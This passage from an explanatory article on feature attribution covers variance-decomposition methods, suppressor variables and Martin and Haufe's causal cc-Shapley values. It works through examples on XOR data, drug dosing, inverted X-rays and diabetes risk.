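*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives a way to separate these two cases. It starts from the explained variance lost by training the best possible model without a feature. It then splits this loss into what the feature explains alone, what the feature adds through interactions such as XOR, and what it adds or loses through its statistical dependence on the other features.

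In another of their examples, half of the students do their homework and half attend a review session, and those who do their homework tend to skip the session. Homework adds four points to the exam result and the session adds two. Students who attended and students who didn't both average three points, because the missing homework offsets the benefit of the session. The table shows the split for the second feature in each case, as a share of the target's variance.

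| Second feature | Alone | Through interaction | Through dependence | Total loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ in the XOR task | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Microphone that records only hum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Review session | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The split distinguishes the XOR feature from the hum, but it gives the hum and the review session the same profile, even though the session raises a student's score and the hum has no effect on the voice.

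Attendance is still associated with the scores, because students who attended get 2 or 6 points and the others get 0 or 4, so the rule would allow a method to mark it. In other cases the association vanishes completely. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients. Let severity and dose follow a joint normal distribution, each with variance one and with a correlation of 0.5, and let

symptoms = 2 × severity − dose.

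The covariance of dose and symptoms is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, which for normal variables means they are independent. The rule therefore forbids marking the drug, although raising the dose would relieve the symptoms. This is a counterexample to the claim that choosing interventions requires the association property. Exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation can easily make the association too weak to detect.

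Sometimes a suppressor and a feature that helps cause the outcome produce data with the same distribution. Suppose a scanner inverts half of all X-ray films at random. Let y be 1 if a spot on the film is bright and −1 if it is dark, and let x₁ be the spot's brightness in the scan, coded the same way. Let x₂ be −1 if the scanner inverted the film and 1 otherwise. Then x₁ = y·x₂, and because x₂ multiplied by itself is always 1, y = x₁·x₂. The data contain the same four combinations of values as the XOR task, in equal proportions. If x₁ and x₂ were two genes that jointly cause a disease, a researcher would want both marked. Here, x₂ only helps to undo the inversion, so it is a suppressor. No calculation on the data can tell the two situations apart, so the researcher has to know what causes what.

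### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe build that knowledge into the Shapley value. Their cc-Shapley values average what a feature adds when someone has set the other features instead of observing them. For a feature xⱼ and a set S of other features, called the context, this contribution is

E[y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[y | do(S)],

where do(S) means that an experimenter has fixed the features in S and so cut them off from their usual causes. These are interventions in the world, unlike the "interventional" values of Chen and colleagues, which change only the numbers that enter a model.

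Take a patient in their breakfast example who ate 110 grams of carbohydrate and has a glucose reading of 130. The equation and distributions in the paper give the following chances of diabetes:

| What the doctor knows | Chance of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Carbohydrate only | 15% |
| Glucose only | 17.7% |
| Both | about 0.01% |

Learning about the large breakfast doesn't change the chance of diabetes if the doctor knows nothing else, but lowers it by 17.7 percentage points if the doctor has already seen the glucose reading. The ordinary Shapley value of carbohydrate is the average of these two changes, −8.9 points, so the breakfast looks protective. If an experimenter has set the glucose to 130, learning about the breakfast doesn't change the chance of diabetes, so both contributions and the cc-Shapley value are zero.

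Glucose gets −6.1 points under both methods. A reading of 130 is slightly high in general but low after such a breakfast. The breakfast therefore still affects how the reading is interpreted, but glucose gets the credit. The method also gives a sensible answer for the X-ray films. If x₁ and x₂ are genes and y = 1, each gets 0.5. If x₂ is instead the scanner's setting, x₁ still gets 0.5 and x₂ gets zero.

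The causal values don't add up to the full change in the prediction, although many people expect this of Shapley values. They sum to −6.1 points, while the ordinary values sum to −15, the whole change from 15% to almost nothing. The causal formula also uses the disease itself and no model's output, so two models that rely on different features would get the same values. A developer who wants to find a fault in one of them needs another method.

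Martin and Haufe give a second simulated example, in which the patient has not eaten and the features are glucose, average blood sugar and BMI. A high BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes in these data, but its ordinary Shapley value is negative. This is because BMI and diabetes both affect the two blood measurements, so a high blood reading is weaker evidence of diabetes when the patient's BMI is also high. The cc-Shapley value of a high BMI is positive.

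The main drawback is that someone has to know the causal graph, the diagram of which variable affects which. Martin and Haufe also simulated 3,000 linear systems with eight features each, where an algorithm could work out the graph from the data because the noise was not normally distributed. In general, the graph requires expert knowledge. For a test on real measurements, they chose eight proteins whose graph biologists had already worked out. For two of these, PKC and P38, the causal values were closer than the ordinary values to the protein's own association with the target. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody knows the correct importance of these proteins, and the XOR task shows that a feature's own association can be a poor guide.

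The graph also has to be complete. In the drug example, cc-Shapley gives the dose some importance if severity is recorded. Otherwise, the only contribution left is the dose's own association with the symptoms, which is zero, so the method misses a treatment that works.

Computation is a further obstacle, because the number of contexts for each feature doubles with every feature added, and each context requires two fitted models. Eight features give 128 contexts per feature, while an image of only 64 pixels gives about nine billion billion. Faster approximations might help, but Martin and Haufe see a more basic problem with images. In a causal graph, each variable must always mean the same thing, but a pixel can show a cat's ear in one photograph and grass in the next.
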